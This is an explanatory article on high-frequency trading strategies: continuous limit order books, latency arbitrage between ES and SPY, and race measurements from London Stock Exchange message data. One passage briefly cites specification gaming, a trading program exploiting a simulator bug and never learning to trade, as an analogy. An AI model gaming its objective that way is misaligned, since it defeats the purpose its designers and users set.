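# High-Frequency Trading Strategies That Exploit Order Types and Continuous Matching

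## How an electronic exchange matches orders

An electronic exchange is a computer system that takes in orders to buy and sell shares, futures or other contracts and matches them according to published rules. High-frequency trading is trading by programs that send, change and cancel such orders in thousandths or millionths of a second, mostly with the trading firm's own money. Since the 1990s, these firms have found ways to profit from details of the matching rules that the rule-makers did not plan for. Some race to trade against prices that have just gone out of date, and some trade mainly to collect the payments that exchanges offer for posted orders. Others have used unusual order types to get ahead in line, or posted orders that they meant to cancel.

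### A small order book

Most stock and futures exchanges run a continuous limit order book, which is a list of unfilled buy and sell orders. The exchange tries to match each new order against this list as it arrives. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it can wait in the book until somebody trades against it. A market order has no price limit and trades at once at the best price available. Suppose the book for an invented stock holds these orders, with a letter for each trader and the earliest order first at each price.

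| Side | Price | Shares in line |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.02 | 400 (F) |
| Sell | $10.01 | 300 (D), then 200 (E) |
| Buy | $9.99 | 200 (A), then 300 (B) |
| Buy | $9.98 | 400 (C) |

A bid is a price to buy, and an offer is a price to sell. The spread is the gap between the best bid, $9.99, and the best offer, $10.01, which is two cents. The tick size is the smallest allowed step between two prices, one cent in this example, so nobody can bid $9.995. The exchange ranks the orders by price-time priority, which means that the best-priced order trades first and, at equal prices, the earliest one does.

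A new trader, G, sends a limit order to buy 100 shares at $9.99. Nobody is selling that low, so the order joins the book behind A's and B's orders, which total 500 shares. A bid of $10.00 would have put G ahead of everyone, because the exchange ranks orders by price before time. Next, a market order to sell 400 shares fills all 200 of A's shares and 200 of B's. B cancels the remaining 100, which leaves G first in line at $9.99. That position can be valuable when many orders are waiting at the same price. A second market order, to sell 300 shares, fills G's 100 at $9.99. No bids remain at that price, so the other 200 shares go to C at $9.98. The seller receives $2,995, a little over $9.98 a share, and the spread widens to three cents.

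In each of these trades, one party (the maker) had an order waiting, and the other (the taker) sent the order that traded against it. Many exchanges base their fees on this distinction. The role depends on what the order does, so the same person can be both. If someone now sends a limit order to buy 600 shares at $10.01, it buys the 500 shares offered by D and E, and the remaining 100 stay in the book as the new best bid. The sender is a taker for the 500 shares and a maker for the other 100.

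Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, count two properties of this order book as core to its design. The best bid is always below the best offer once the exchange has processed an order, and every trade takes place between the orders with the highest priority at that time. An engineer can check both properties against the program code.

Real exchanges add many instructions to the plain limit and market order. An immediate-or-cancel order trades whatever it can on arrival, and the rest is canceled. A hidden order waits in the book, but other traders cannot see it. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) that trades against hidden orders at the median exchange rose from 16.0 percent of the volume in ordinary stocks in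 early 2015 to 30.7 percent in the spring of 2025.

### What the maker earns and what it loses

A market maker might keep a bid at $9.99 and an offer at $10.01, buying from impatient sellers and selling to impatient buyers. If it buys and sells the same number of shares at those prices, it earns two cents a share and ends up holding none. In a quiet market, this looks easily profitable.

G bought at $9.99 in the trade that used up the $9.99 bids, and could then resell immediately only for $9.98. A buy order at the front of the line fills when someone wants to sell a large amount, and large sellers sometimes have information the buyer lacks. Adverse selection is the maker's loss when its order trades just before the price moves against it. Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that Glosten and Milgrom showed in 1985 how a dealer who knows that some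 customers are better informed sets a spread to compensate.

Suppose a share is worth $10.00 based on what everyone knows, and news is about to move its value to $10.05 or $9.95 with equal chance. Ten takers each trade 100 shares at the maker's quotes of $9.99 and $10.01. Eight of them know nothing about the news, which is as likely to help the maker as to hurt it, so the maker gains an average of one cent a share from them, or $8 in total. The other two know which way the price will go. They buy at $10.01 before the value rises to $10.05, or sell at $9.99 before it falls to $9.95, so the maker loses four cents a share to them, also $8 in total. On average, the maker breaks even over the ten trades.

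More generally, let *m* be the fraction of takers who know the news, *J* the size of the price jump, and *h* half the spread. The maker gains *h* from each uninformed share and loses *J* − *h* on each informed one, so it breaks even when (1 − *m*)*h* = *m*(*J* − *h*), which reduces to *h* = *mJ*. With two informed takers in ten and a five-cent jump, *h* is one cent, as above. With three in ten it is one and a half cents, and a maker that goes on quoting a two-cent spread loses $5 over the ten trades. So makers widen their quotes when they suspect informed trading, and the uninformed pay for it, since it is their money that covers the loss. (The one-cent tick gets in the way here, because the maker cannot quote $9.985.)

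"Informed" is a slightly misleading word here, because the model requires only that some takers act on news before the maker does. A taker with a faster connection can do this using public news, and a maker that cancels its order within the same fraction of a second avoids the loss. Both sides therefore have a reason to be fast even if nobody in the market has private information.

### High-frequency trading firms

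Aldridge writes that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. These or similar firms also practise arbitrage, buying an asset where its price is lower and selling it, or a close substitute, where the price is higher. If one exchange shows an offer of $10.01 and another a bid of $10.02, the first trader to reach both earns a cent a share. The arbitrageur usually trades against orders already posted, and the market maker whose price was out of line is often another high-frequency firm.

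The two activities seem to have opposite effects on other people's trading costs. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on Nasdaq records that identify high-frequency firms, then used it to estimate their activity in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. Spreads were 28 percent lower where fast firms did one standard deviation more making, and 38 percent higher where they did one standard deviation more taking. This pattern is what one would expect from adverse selection. But market conditions also influence how much fast firms trade, and the researchers emphasize the signs and relative sizes of the figures and do not treat them as exact causal effects.

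Estimates of how much trading these firms do depend on how the firms are defined. Under the French regulator's test, described by Ibikunle and colleagues, a firm qualifies if, for instance, it cancels at least 100,000 orders a year and its cancelled orders last less time than the market average. The European Securities and Markets Authority tried two definitions on data from May 2013 for 100 stocks in nine EU countries. The firms' share of value traded was 24 percent under one and 43 percent under the other, as Flanagan (2014) reported in *Esma Struggles to Define HFT*. The lower figure left out the fast trading of investment banks, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. Fast firms send many orders that never trade, and the same article put their share of orders sent much higher, at 58 or 76 percent depending on the definition.

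In *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, O'Connor (2025) puts the combined share of non-bank market makers and high-frequency firms at close to 45 percent of US stock volume. O'Connor works for a broker, Liquidnet, and gives no method, and his category is wider than high-frequency trading on exchanges. Older Nasdaq records cover less but are more reliable. In 120 stocks in 2009, high-frequency firms were the taker in 33.1 percent of volume and the maker in 25.0 percent. These figures cannot be added because some trades had a high-frequency firm on both sides, so the share of volume with at least one such firm was between 33 and 58 percent. "Between a third and a half" is probably a fair rough summary for a general reader.

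### Some twenty exchanges and one set of rules

Unlike the invented stock above, a real US stock trades on many order books at once. In June 2026 the SEC counted 17 operating stock exchanges and three more with approval to open, compared with eight in 2005 (plus Nasdaq, which was not yet formally an exchange). Judging by their names, 12 of the 17 belong to three groups, NYSE, Nasdaq and Cboe. These groups handled 45.1 or 51.2 percent of US stock trading, depending on the measure, according to *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026), published by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. About half of all trading takes place off the exchanges, with dealers and on private trading systems.

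Stock trading is divided among many exchanges partly because of policy. In 1975 Congress directed the SEC to build a national market system in which, among other things, exchanges would compete. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules meant to link the separate exchanges without merging them. The central one is Rule 611, the trade-through rule. If one exchange displays an offer of $10.01 and a market order to buy arrives at another whose best offer is $10.02, the second exchange may not simply fill the order at $10.02. It has to match the better price, send the order to the first exchange, or cancel it back to the broker.

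The protection has limits that matter to a fast trader. It covers only the best displayed price on each exchange. It also gives price priority across exchanges but not time priority, so an order that has waited an hour on one exchange has no priority over an order that just joined another at the same price. The protection has nine exceptions, of which fast traders probably use the intermarket sweep order most. This is a limit order whose sender promises to have simultaneously sent matching orders to every exchange with a better price, so the exchange that receives it can trade immediately without checking the others.

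Other parts of Regulation NMS set the minimum tick and cap the fee for trading against a displayed price, originally at 30 cents per 100 shares. Rule 610(e) requires exchanges to have rules against locked markets, in which the best bid on one exchange equals the best offer on another. In 2024 the SEC voted to cut the fee cap to 10 cents per 100 shares and to allow half-cent ticks in some stocks. These changes are due to start in November 2026, but part of the industry has asked the SEC to delay them.

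Rule 611 helps new exchanges because brokers elsewhere cannot ignore an exchange that displays the best price in a stock. Several commenters told the SEC that the rule keeps open exchanges that would otherwise have closed, and some also blamed it for the growth of complex order types. The SEC now largely agrees with the critics, and in June 2026 it proposed to repeal both Rule 611 and the ban on locked markets. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, expects that changes could come in early 2027. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, attributes a first-quarter timeline to a senior SEC official.

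### Strategies nobody planned, and who finds them

Inverso and colleagues separate a market's core properties from what they call strategic ones, which come from the way traders use the rules. Their example of a strategic property is racing to trade against an outdated quote. The matching program works correctly when this happens, so checking its code would not reveal the race.

From here on, an unintended strategy is one that profits under a set of rules in a way the rule-makers did not plan for. Ordinary market making is not one, since order books exist so that people will post orders. Neither is the normal use of sweep orders, for which the SEC wrote an explicit exception. Calling a strategy unintended requires some evidence of what the rule-makers intended, and for US stocks there is a good deal of it, because the SEC has to publish its reasons. In 2005 it said that it wanted Rule 611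 to encourage people to display limit orders. Hidden trading has grown since then, which may be an unintended result of the rule, though other causes are possible, but hidden trading is not in itself a strategy.

An automated optimizer is a program that searches for or learns a strategy based on how well it scores. A program that carries out a strategy written by a person is not an optimizer, no matter how fast it runs or how little anyone supervises it. The distinction is blurred in practice. For example, when a firm runs a thousand versions of its quoting program on past data and keeps the most profitable one, a machine does part of the search, but people chose how the versions could differ.

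Researchers in artificial intelligence use a related term, specification gaming, for cases where an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. For example, a program trained to make money in a simulated market that mistakenly fills every order at the last traded price may learn to exploit that mistake and never learn to trade. This resembles a firm profiting from a badly drafted exchange rule, and the resemblance tempts people to cite the history of high-frequency trading as early evidence of what optimizing machines will do.

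Whether a strategy is such evidence depends on who found it. If traders read the rulebook, noticed an opening and had a program built to use it, the ingenuity was human and the machine contributed speed. One could object that this hardly matters, because whoever finds an opening profits and a market full of competing firms is a kind of search. The cases therefore have to show whether the people who wrote the rules had really failed to plan for each strategy, and whether a person or a program discovered it.

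## The race between Chicago and New York to trade the same stock index

Latency arbitrage is trading against a quote that new public information has made out of date, before the trader who posted it can cancel it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied it in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, using two products that track the same stock index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. They argued that the profits come from the continuous limit order book itself and would persist however fast and competitive traders became.

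### Two products, one index

The S&P 500 index is a weighted average of the share prices of about 500 large US companies. ES, the E-mini S&P 500 future, is a contract traded in Chicago. Its buyer gains $50 for every point the index rises by a set date and loses $50 for every point it falls. SPY is a fund traded in New York that owns the shares in the index, and one SPY share is worth about a tenth of the index level. One ES contract therefore carries roughly the same risk as 500 SPY shares.

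Someone who owns 500 SPY shares and has sold one ES contract barely gains or loses when the index moves. If ES becomes expensive relative to SPY, a trader can buy the shares, sell the contract and wait for the prices to converge. Many traders look for this opportunity, and their orders push the prices back into line. The prices never match exactly, because an SPY holder ties up cash and receives dividends while an ES holder does neither, and because the fund tracks the index imperfectly. But these differences change slowly, so a jump in one price should come with a matching jump in the other.

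### What the price records show

Budish and colleagues used the exchanges' own data feeds, timestamped in milliseconds, for 2005 to 2011. Over a day, an hour or a minute, the two prices moved almost in lockstep. For shorter periods, they computed the correlation between the price changes, which is 1 when two prices always move together in proportion and 0 when their movements have no linear relation. An earlier draft with the same title, by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), gives median correlations for 2011 of about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and under 0.01 over one millisecond. The share prices of similar companies, such as Home Depot and Lowe's, also had essentially no correlation at the shortest intervals.

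This is partly because light takes roughly 4 milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York, so no price in New York can respond to a jump in Chicago any sooner. The economists repeated the calculation on Chicago time, on New York time and with each market on its own clock, and the correlation stayed close to zero each time. They also concede that the result is obvious in hindsight, since each product has its own order book and nothing moves the two books at the same instant. The gap matters because someone can trade on it.

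The economists' example comes from August 9, 2011. At 1:51:39.590 p.m. Chicago time, the ES price had just jumped by about 2.5 index points and SPY had not yet reacted. Whoever bought SPY and sold ES first could take the difference, worth up to $125 for each ES contract sold against 500 SPY shares. Standard & Poor's had cut the US government's credit rating four days earlier and share prices were swinging widely, although the economists describe the day as ordinary. The typical opportunity was much smaller, with a median profit of about 0.08 index points, or $4 per contract.

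Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand such opportunities on an average day in their 2013 draft and about 800 in the published article. They valued them at around $75 million a year in total, or a few hundred dollars each. The number varied a lot over time, almost entirely because of volatility. When prices move more, one market's price falls behind the other's more often.

The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. Each opportunity starts with a jump in one price, and the size of the jump does not depend on how quickly traders respond. Faster firms close the gap sooner, but the first to trade still collects all of it. In other forms of arbitrage, competition can reduce the profit per unit because more traders chase the same mispricing and each accepts a smaller gain.

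A rough calculation comes close to the figure of 0.08. ES prices move in steps of 0.25 index points, and SPY prices in steps of one cent, which is 0.1 index points. Suppose that both spreads are one tick wide. Buying one product at its offer and selling the other at its bid costs half of each spread relative to the midpoints, or 0.175 points altogether. If ES moves by one tick while SPY stands still, the gap is 0.25 points and the trader keeps 0.075. None of these numbers depends on speed. (They do depend on the tick sizes, so the constant profit may owe something to those as well as to continuous matching.)

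### Three milliseconds for $300 million

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a new fiber-optic cable between Chicago and New York. Older cables followed railway lines and went around mountains. Spread Networks dug a nearly straight route, at an estimated cost of $300 million, and cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. By September 2013 microwave links, which send signals through the air, had cut it to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. Light needs about 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so at most about half a millisecond was left to gain on the route. Firms kept competing on speed elsewhere, and Budish (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Viewpoint* that they now commonly measure their advantages in microseconds or even nanoseconds.

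All the profit available from ES-SPY arbitrage over four years would only just have paid for the cable. The investment made sense because traders can use a fast line between the two cities for many trades at once. Budish lists dozens of closely related pairs, including futures and funds on other stock indexes, gold and crude oil, and Treasury futures and the bonds behind them. Traders also race between exchanges that list the same fund and race to react to news releases.

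The 2013 draft extrapolated from ES-SPY to a total prize of billions of dollars a year but gave no precise number. In his 2023 slides, Budish puts the race at around $10 billion a year and says firms compete on hardware, software, communications links and highly skilled staff. Both totals rely heavily on extrapolation, the later one partly from races recorded on the London Stock Exchange.

The trade between ES and SPY is obvious to anyone who knows what the two products are, so no program had to discover it. Traders had been buying shares against index futures since the 1980s. People decided to lay the cable and wrote programs to react to a jump in ES before other firms' programs did. It is less clear whether the strategy counts as unintended. Budish and colleagues blame the matching rule and explicitly set aside whether high-frequency traders are good or evil. They do not document what the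 designers of electronic order books expected, but it is hard to believe that anyone chose to match orders one at a time so that firms would pay for straighter cables.

### A model of the stale quote

To explain the data, Budish and colleagues built a model descended from that of Glosten and Milgrom, but left out the better-informed customers.

In the model, a single security trades in one order book. Everyone sees a public signal that always equals the security's true value, and anyone holding the security can convert it to cash at that value for free. For example, the security could be SPY and the signal the ES price. Real markets are more complicated, but these assumptions rule out two standard reasons for a bid-ask spread, private information and the risk of holding the security, so any spread that remains must have another cause.

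Investors arrive at random moments, at an average rate of λ_invest, and each wants to buy or sell one unit immediately. They have no special information about its value. *N* equally fast trading firms watch the signal constantly and try to buy below it and sell above it. The signal jumps at random moments, at an average rate of λ_jump, with jump size *J*.

Even when firms compete to undercut each other, with no informed customers and no cost of holding the security, the spread stays above zero because the maker risks trading at stale prices. Suppose one firm acts as the maker and posts a bid and an offer, each *s*/2 from the signal, where *s* is the spread. Each investor who trades pays the maker *s*/2. If the signal then jumps up by *J*, which is more than *s*/2, the maker's offer is below the true value. The maker sends a message to cancel it and post a higher one, while each of the other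 *N* − 1 firms sends an order to buy at the old price, which Budish and colleagues call sniping. The exchange processes these *N* messages one at a time, and only the first matters. The firms are equally fast, so each has a 1/*N* chance of being first. The maker therefore avoids the loss with probability 1/*N* and loses *J* − *s*/2 with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. A downward jump works the same way, with the bid as the stale quote.

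Let *G* be the average gain from a jump to whoever trades on the stale quote. It equals the probability that the jump is larger than *s*/2 multiplied by the average of *J* − *s*/2 in those cases. The maker then earns, per unit of time,

λ_invest · *s*/2 − λ_jump · *G* · (*N* − 1)/*N*

and each of the other firms earns

λ_jump · *G* · 1/*N*.

Any firm can be the maker or one of the snipers, so in equilibrium the two roles have to pay the same. If quoting paid more, another firm would offer a slightly narrower spread, and if it paid less, the maker would stop quoting and join the others. Setting the two amounts equal and moving the losses to the right-hand side gives (*N* − 1)/*N* + 1/*N*, which is 1, so *N* disappears:

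λ_invest · *s*/2 = λ_jump · Pr(*J* > *s*/2) · E(*J* − *s*/2 given *J* > *s*/2)

Pr is probability and E is expected value. This is the condition in Budish's slides, apart from the star he adds to *s* to mark the equilibrium spread. The left side is the money investors pay through the spread. The right side is what stale quotes are worth to the trading firms, and the spread has to be wide enough to make the two equal.

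Suppose ten investors arrive for every jump and each jump is 5 cents. The condition becomes 10 · *s*/2 = 5 − *s*/2, so the half-spread is 5/11 of a cent, or about 0.45 cents, and the full spread is about 0.91 cents. The earlier formula for informed takers, *h* = *mJ*, gives the same answer, even though the maker now knows everything that the firm trading against it knows. Of every eleven trades that could hit the quote, ten come from investors and one comes from a jump, so the half-spread is 1/11 of 5 cents.

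### Why an equally fast maker loses

The maker sends one message in each race, and its rivals send *N* − 1 in total. In the example, the stale quote is worth about 4.55 cents (5 − 5/11) to the firm that reaches it first.

| Trading firms | Chance that the maker is too late | Average earnings of every firm per jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.27 cents |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.91 cents |
| 10 | 9/10 | 0.45 cents |

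With five firms, the maker collects 4.55 cents from investors between jumps and loses an average of 3.64 cents when the jump comes, which leaves 0.91 cents. Each of the other four wins the race one time in five and so also earns an average of 0.91 cents. The maker sometimes cancels its quote in time, but it charges exactly the spread it would if it lost every race. The spread has to cover both its average loss to snipers and the profit it could have expected from sniping instead.

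The table does not change if everyone gets faster equipment. A maker that was faster than every rival could always cancel in time, but its rivals have the same reason to buy speed and can buy it from the same suppliers. If they all do, the maker again has one chance in *N* of canceling in time.

Traders ordinarily profit from information that others lack. Economists expect news that everybody has to enter prices at no cost, because competition between traders eliminates the profit from it. If five firms know that a share offered at $10.00 is worth $10.05, and the owner could collect bids from all of them, they would bid the price up to about $10.05 and the owner would lose nothing. In a continuous order book, the exchange handles messages one by one, so some buyer is always first and gets the share at $10.00.

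Budish and colleagues relate this to what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called "foreknowledge" in 1971, the ability to profit by learning a little early what everyone is about to learn. In their model, the profit remains even though the head start has shrunk to nothing. As a remedy, they propose frequent batch auctions, which would make firms compete on price.

### Where the investors' money goes

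Equal speed is expensive. If each firm has to spend an amount *c* per unit of time to stay in the race, more firms join until the total cost uses up the prize:

λ_invest · *s*/2 = *N* · *c*

In the example, if staying in the race costs each firm 0.91 cents per jump, five firms take part and all just break even. Investors pay 4.55 cents per jump, which goes to the suppliers of cables, microwave towers and engineers. Cheaper technology would not help investors, because the cost, *c*, does not appear in the condition that sets the spread. If the cost halved, the spread would stay at 0.91 cents and ten firms would race instead of five. This fits the data from 2005 to 2011, when firms became much faster but the profit per opportunity did not change.

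The trading firms would be better off if they all agreed not to spend the money on faster lines. The same five firms, all equally slow, would still win the same share of the races and could keep their earnings. But any one of them could then buy a slightly faster line and win every race, so the agreement would not last. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice makes all of them worse off. The race also wastes resources, beyond transferring money from investors to traders, because it uses up real cables and the working time of skilled people.

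Stale quotes also make it more expensive to trade large amounts. Suppose that only one of the ten investors who arrive between jumps wants a second unit. A maker that offers a second unit sells it to an investor once per jump, and snipers can take it once per jump, so for that unit the condition is *s*/2 = 5 − *s*/2. The half-spread is 2.5 cents, more than five times that of the first unit. In general, a maker's losses on a stale quote grow in proportion to the amount it offers, while its income grows more slowly because few investors want to trade large amounts. Makers therefore offer less at the best price than they otherwise would.

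### Does the race help anyone else?

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, summarizes defenders' argument that high-frequency trading makes markets more efficient and more liquid, meaning easier to trade in.

The argument that speed improves liquidity is clearly right when only one maker becomes faster, because that maker can cancel sooner, lose less to adverse selection and quote a narrower spread. In the model of Budish and colleagues, however, everyone can buy the same technology. Makers buy it too, but they still usually lose the race to cancel because they are outnumbered.

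Defenders can also point out that spreads are narrower than they were before electronic trading. The economists do not dispute this, but they claim that spreads are still wider than they need to be with current technology. Evidence that spreads are narrower where fast firms do more market making, like the estimates of Ibikunle and colleagues, does not settle the disagreement because it compares markets that all match orders continuously. The ES-SPY figures do not settle it either, because they show that stale quotes are frequent and profitable to trade against, but not how much of the ordinary spread covers the resulting losses. The direct evidence on that comes from later work on London trading records.

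The other argument for speed is that it makes prices more accurate, which is true, but the gain appears small. Someone who buys SPY just after ES has risen pushes SPY toward its correct value, and the sooner this happens, the less time SPY spends at the wrong price. A thousand gaps a day of 7 milliseconds each add up to 7 seconds in a trading day of 23,400 seconds. At the 2005 duration of 97 milliseconds, they would have added up to about a minute and a half. These totals are rough because the durations are medians, and a few long gaps could add a good deal. It is hard to see what decision about a company or an investment depends on the difference. Budish gives the example of earnings reports, which a company publishes once a quarter, or about every 8 billion milliseconds, when the market is closed.

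In the model, quotes would be accurate even without the snipers, because the maker replaces its own quote as soon as the signal moves. Defenders could reply that real makers watch the signal so closely only because they are afraid of being too late. This seems fair, though if the danger were smaller, a maker would still want its quotes to be roughly right and would just have less reason to pay for the last half millisecond.

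The model also has no tick size. The spread in the example is 0.91 cents, but on a US exchange the maker would have to quote a spread of at least one cent for a stock like SPY, which is more than it needs to cover its losses. If the model's numbers were realistic, eliminating stale-quote trading would leave the displayed spread at one cent, and investors would gain mainly because makers would offer more shares at that spread.

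## Trading races recorded in London Stock Exchange message data

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counted races across a whole stock market, using records that exchanges normally keep private. The ES-SPY study covered only one pair of products, so its figure for the total cost of latency arbitrage was a guess scaled up from that pair. Budish co-wrote both studies, and Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the UK's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

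### Why the public record hides a race

An exchange's public data feed lists the changes to its order book. In the invented stock from earlier, D and E together offer 500 shares at $10.01. News then makes the share worth $10.05. Three firms each send an immediate-or-cancel order for all 500 shares, while D and E send messages to cancel. The exchange processes one firm's order first, and that firm buys them all. The other two orders expire, and the cancellations arrive too late. The public feed lists the purchase of 500 shares at $10.01, just as it would if a pension fund had bought them without a race.

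The exchange tells two of the losing firms that their orders expired, and it tells D and E that they were too late to cancel. Message data include these replies and all other messages between traders and the exchange, so a researcher can see who tried and failed. As far as Aquilina and colleagues know, nobody had used such data for research before.

The FCA used its legal powers to get the messages from the London Stock Exchange. They cover the FTSE 350, the 350 most valuable listed UK companies, from August 17 to October 16, 2015. Excluding one day with corrupted records left 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. A device at the outer edge of the exchange's network recorded when each message arrived, to the microsecond. This is the right place to time a race because traders can't influence a message after it gets there.

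### What counts as a race

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when two or more participants tried at the same time to trade against or cancel orders in the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one had to be trying to trade, at least one had to succeed, and at least one had to fail.

The timing condition is difficult to apply because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. The researchers treated two messages as simultaneous if the later sender could not have been reacting to the earlier message. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least 29 more to respond. A message arriving 100 microseconds after another therefore could not be a response to it. The sum of these two times, which the researchers call the information horizon, averaged about 200 microseconds.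 They capped it at 500 because over a longer period the later sender might have seen new prices elsewhere.

If messages arrived at random at their average rate, two would land on the same side of the book within 200 microseconds of each other about 1.4 times a day in a typical FTSE 100 stock (one of the 100 largest). The data contain 537 races a day, so coincidence explains almost none of them.

### Who raced, and for how much

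Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, 537 races is about one a minute. The other 250 stocks averaged 70 a day, and some had hardly any. Most often, the winner's message arrived 5 to 10 microseconds before the first loser's, though the median gap was 46 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the message that arrived first lost, because the exchange's entry computers take different amounts of time to pass messages on.

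Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds per day in the average FTSE 100 stock, but about 22 percent of FTSE 100 trading volume took place during them.

Six firms accounted for over 80 percent of both wins and losses. The most successful firm won 21 percent of the races and was the first loser in another 18 percent, roughly as expected if several firms are about equally fast and luck often decides which one wins.

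The cancellations look less like the basic model, in which a fast maker tries to withdraw its quote while other firms try to trade against it. The average London race had about three attempts to trade and only 0.4 attempts to cancel, and takers won 90 percent of races. The top six firms did about 80 percent of the taking in races but had posted only 42 percent of the orders that takers hit. Slower participants posted the rest and rarely tried to cancel.

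Aquilina and colleagues show that a small extension of the model allows for this. Since the model's spread compensates a maker even for losing every race, a slow maker can post quotes and break even, while a fast firm earns the same from quoting as from sniping. The model therefore does not predict which firms will quote, and in London four of the six fastest firms mostly left quoting to others.

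The study values each race by comparing its price with the midpoint between the best bid and offer ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick a share, or roughly £2 in total, and one race in ten was worth about £8 or more. The median race was worth nothing, and across all 350 stocks 29 percent of races had lost money after ten seconds. The firms were evidently acting on signals that were right on average but often wrong, whereas the signal in the model always equals the true value.

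The records also do not show what signal the firms were reacting to, or whether a person chose that signal or a program learned it. In about 12 percent of races, though, the best price had just moved in a way that suggests the firms were competing for a generously priced new order rather than reacting to outside news.

### From half a tick to a tax

Race profits in the 350 stocks came to about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading in them. They were 0.53 basis points of the value of trading outside races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues call this the latency arbitrage tax, because makers who lose money in races have to recover it from everyone else through the spread.

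To estimate how much cheaper trading would be without races, they put privately informed traders back into the model. Let λ_public be the rate of price jumps that everybody sees and λ_private the rate of jumps that only one trader knows about. As before, *G* is the average amount a maker loses on a stale quote when the price jumps. In a continuous market, investors pay for both kinds of loss:

λ_invest · *s*/2 = (λ_public + λ_private) · *G*

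In a market that prevents races, λ_public drops out and the spread narrows. Some algebra gives the size of the reduction, as a fraction of the original spread:

λ_public · *G* / ((λ_invest + λ_private) · *s*/2)

Eliminating races would reduce the half-spread by a fraction equal to total race profits divided by the total that takers pay in half-spreads outside races. Message data are enough to measure both totals. Suppose there are ten investors and one privately informed trader for every public jump, and every jump is 5 cents. The half-spread is 0.83 cents with races and 0.45 cents without them, a reduction of 45 percent, which matches the formula. In London, the tax was 0.53 basis points and the half-spread that takers paid was a little over 3 basis points, so the reduction would be about 17 percent.

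This assumes that makers compete hard enough to pass on the whole saving. Like the earlier model, it also ignores the tick size.

Makers' results suggest that their losses come from races. After accounting for the price change over the next ten seconds, makers earned an average of 0.23 basis points on trades outside races and lost 1.83 on trades in races. The top six firms lost 1.70 basis points when others traded against their quotes in races, only slightly less than the 1.93 that other firms lost. Speed helped the top firms cancel more often but did little to reduce their losses on the quotes they failed to cancel.

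The study also attributes about a third of the spread to races. This share is larger than the 17 percent because it counts the whole price movement after a race trade, whereas the 17 percent is what remains after subtracting the half-spread the sniper pays to trade. The 17 percent is the better guide to what investors would save.

### How much depends on the definition

All these totals depend on how close together messages must be to count as one race, and on how many participants a race must have. Aquilina and colleagues repeated the whole analysis under other definitions. The last three columns cover all 350 stocks, and the tax is a share of all trading.

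| Participants and time window | Races per FTSE 100 stock per day | Share of volume in races | Tax (basis points) | Cut in cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more, 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 3 or more, information horizon | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| 2 or more, information horizon (main estimate) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 2 or more, 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
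| 2 or more, 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

Changing only the window leaves average profit near half a tick per share. A longer window captures more races, including some between firms with slower equipment, but it also includes messages whose senders had time to see what the first firm did. A very short window misses genuine races. The main definition seems a sensible compromise, but the result is probably better summarized as between 7 and 42 percent, most likely near 17, which is much less precise than the usual summary of the study.

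Counting only races that include an attempt to cancel reduces the number of races and their total cost to about 30 percent of the main estimate. This requirement seems too strict, because a slow maker with a stale quote loses the same money whether or not it sends a cancel message that arrives too late.

### Five billion dollars a year

Over the 43 days, race profits rose and fell with trading volume, which alone explains 81 percent of their daily variation. Aquilina and colleagues therefore multiplied volume by the tax rate to estimate profits elsewhere. This gives about £60 million a year for the UK and $4.8 billion for the world's stock exchanges in 2018. The 2018 estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion using the lowest and highest tax rates in the table. The global estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy, is $6.5 billion.

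The worldwide figure uses London's tax rate from the fall of 2015 for every stock exchange. Markets differ in how many exchanges trade the same stock, how far apart those exchanges are and how important index funds are, all of which could affect how often quotes go stale. The US has many more exchanges than the UK, so its rate may well be higher, but nobody has measured it with message data. The volume figures include some exchanges' opening and closing auctions, which have no such races, and omit private trading systems known as dark pools. Many dark pools copy prices from exchanges, and those prices can be stale too. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 percent of dark-pool trades at stale prices.

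The total is also proportional to trading volume. According to *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026), US stock trading averaged about $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, about half of it on exchanges. At London's rate, races on US exchanges alone would be worth about $5.8 billion a year, compared with $2.8 billion for the same market in 2018. It is unclear whether a rate from 2015 still holds after ten more years of investment in speed.

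### Measurements from other markets

Aquilina and colleagues hoped that regulators elsewhere would repeat the study. The more recent measurements use public data, so the losers are missing again.

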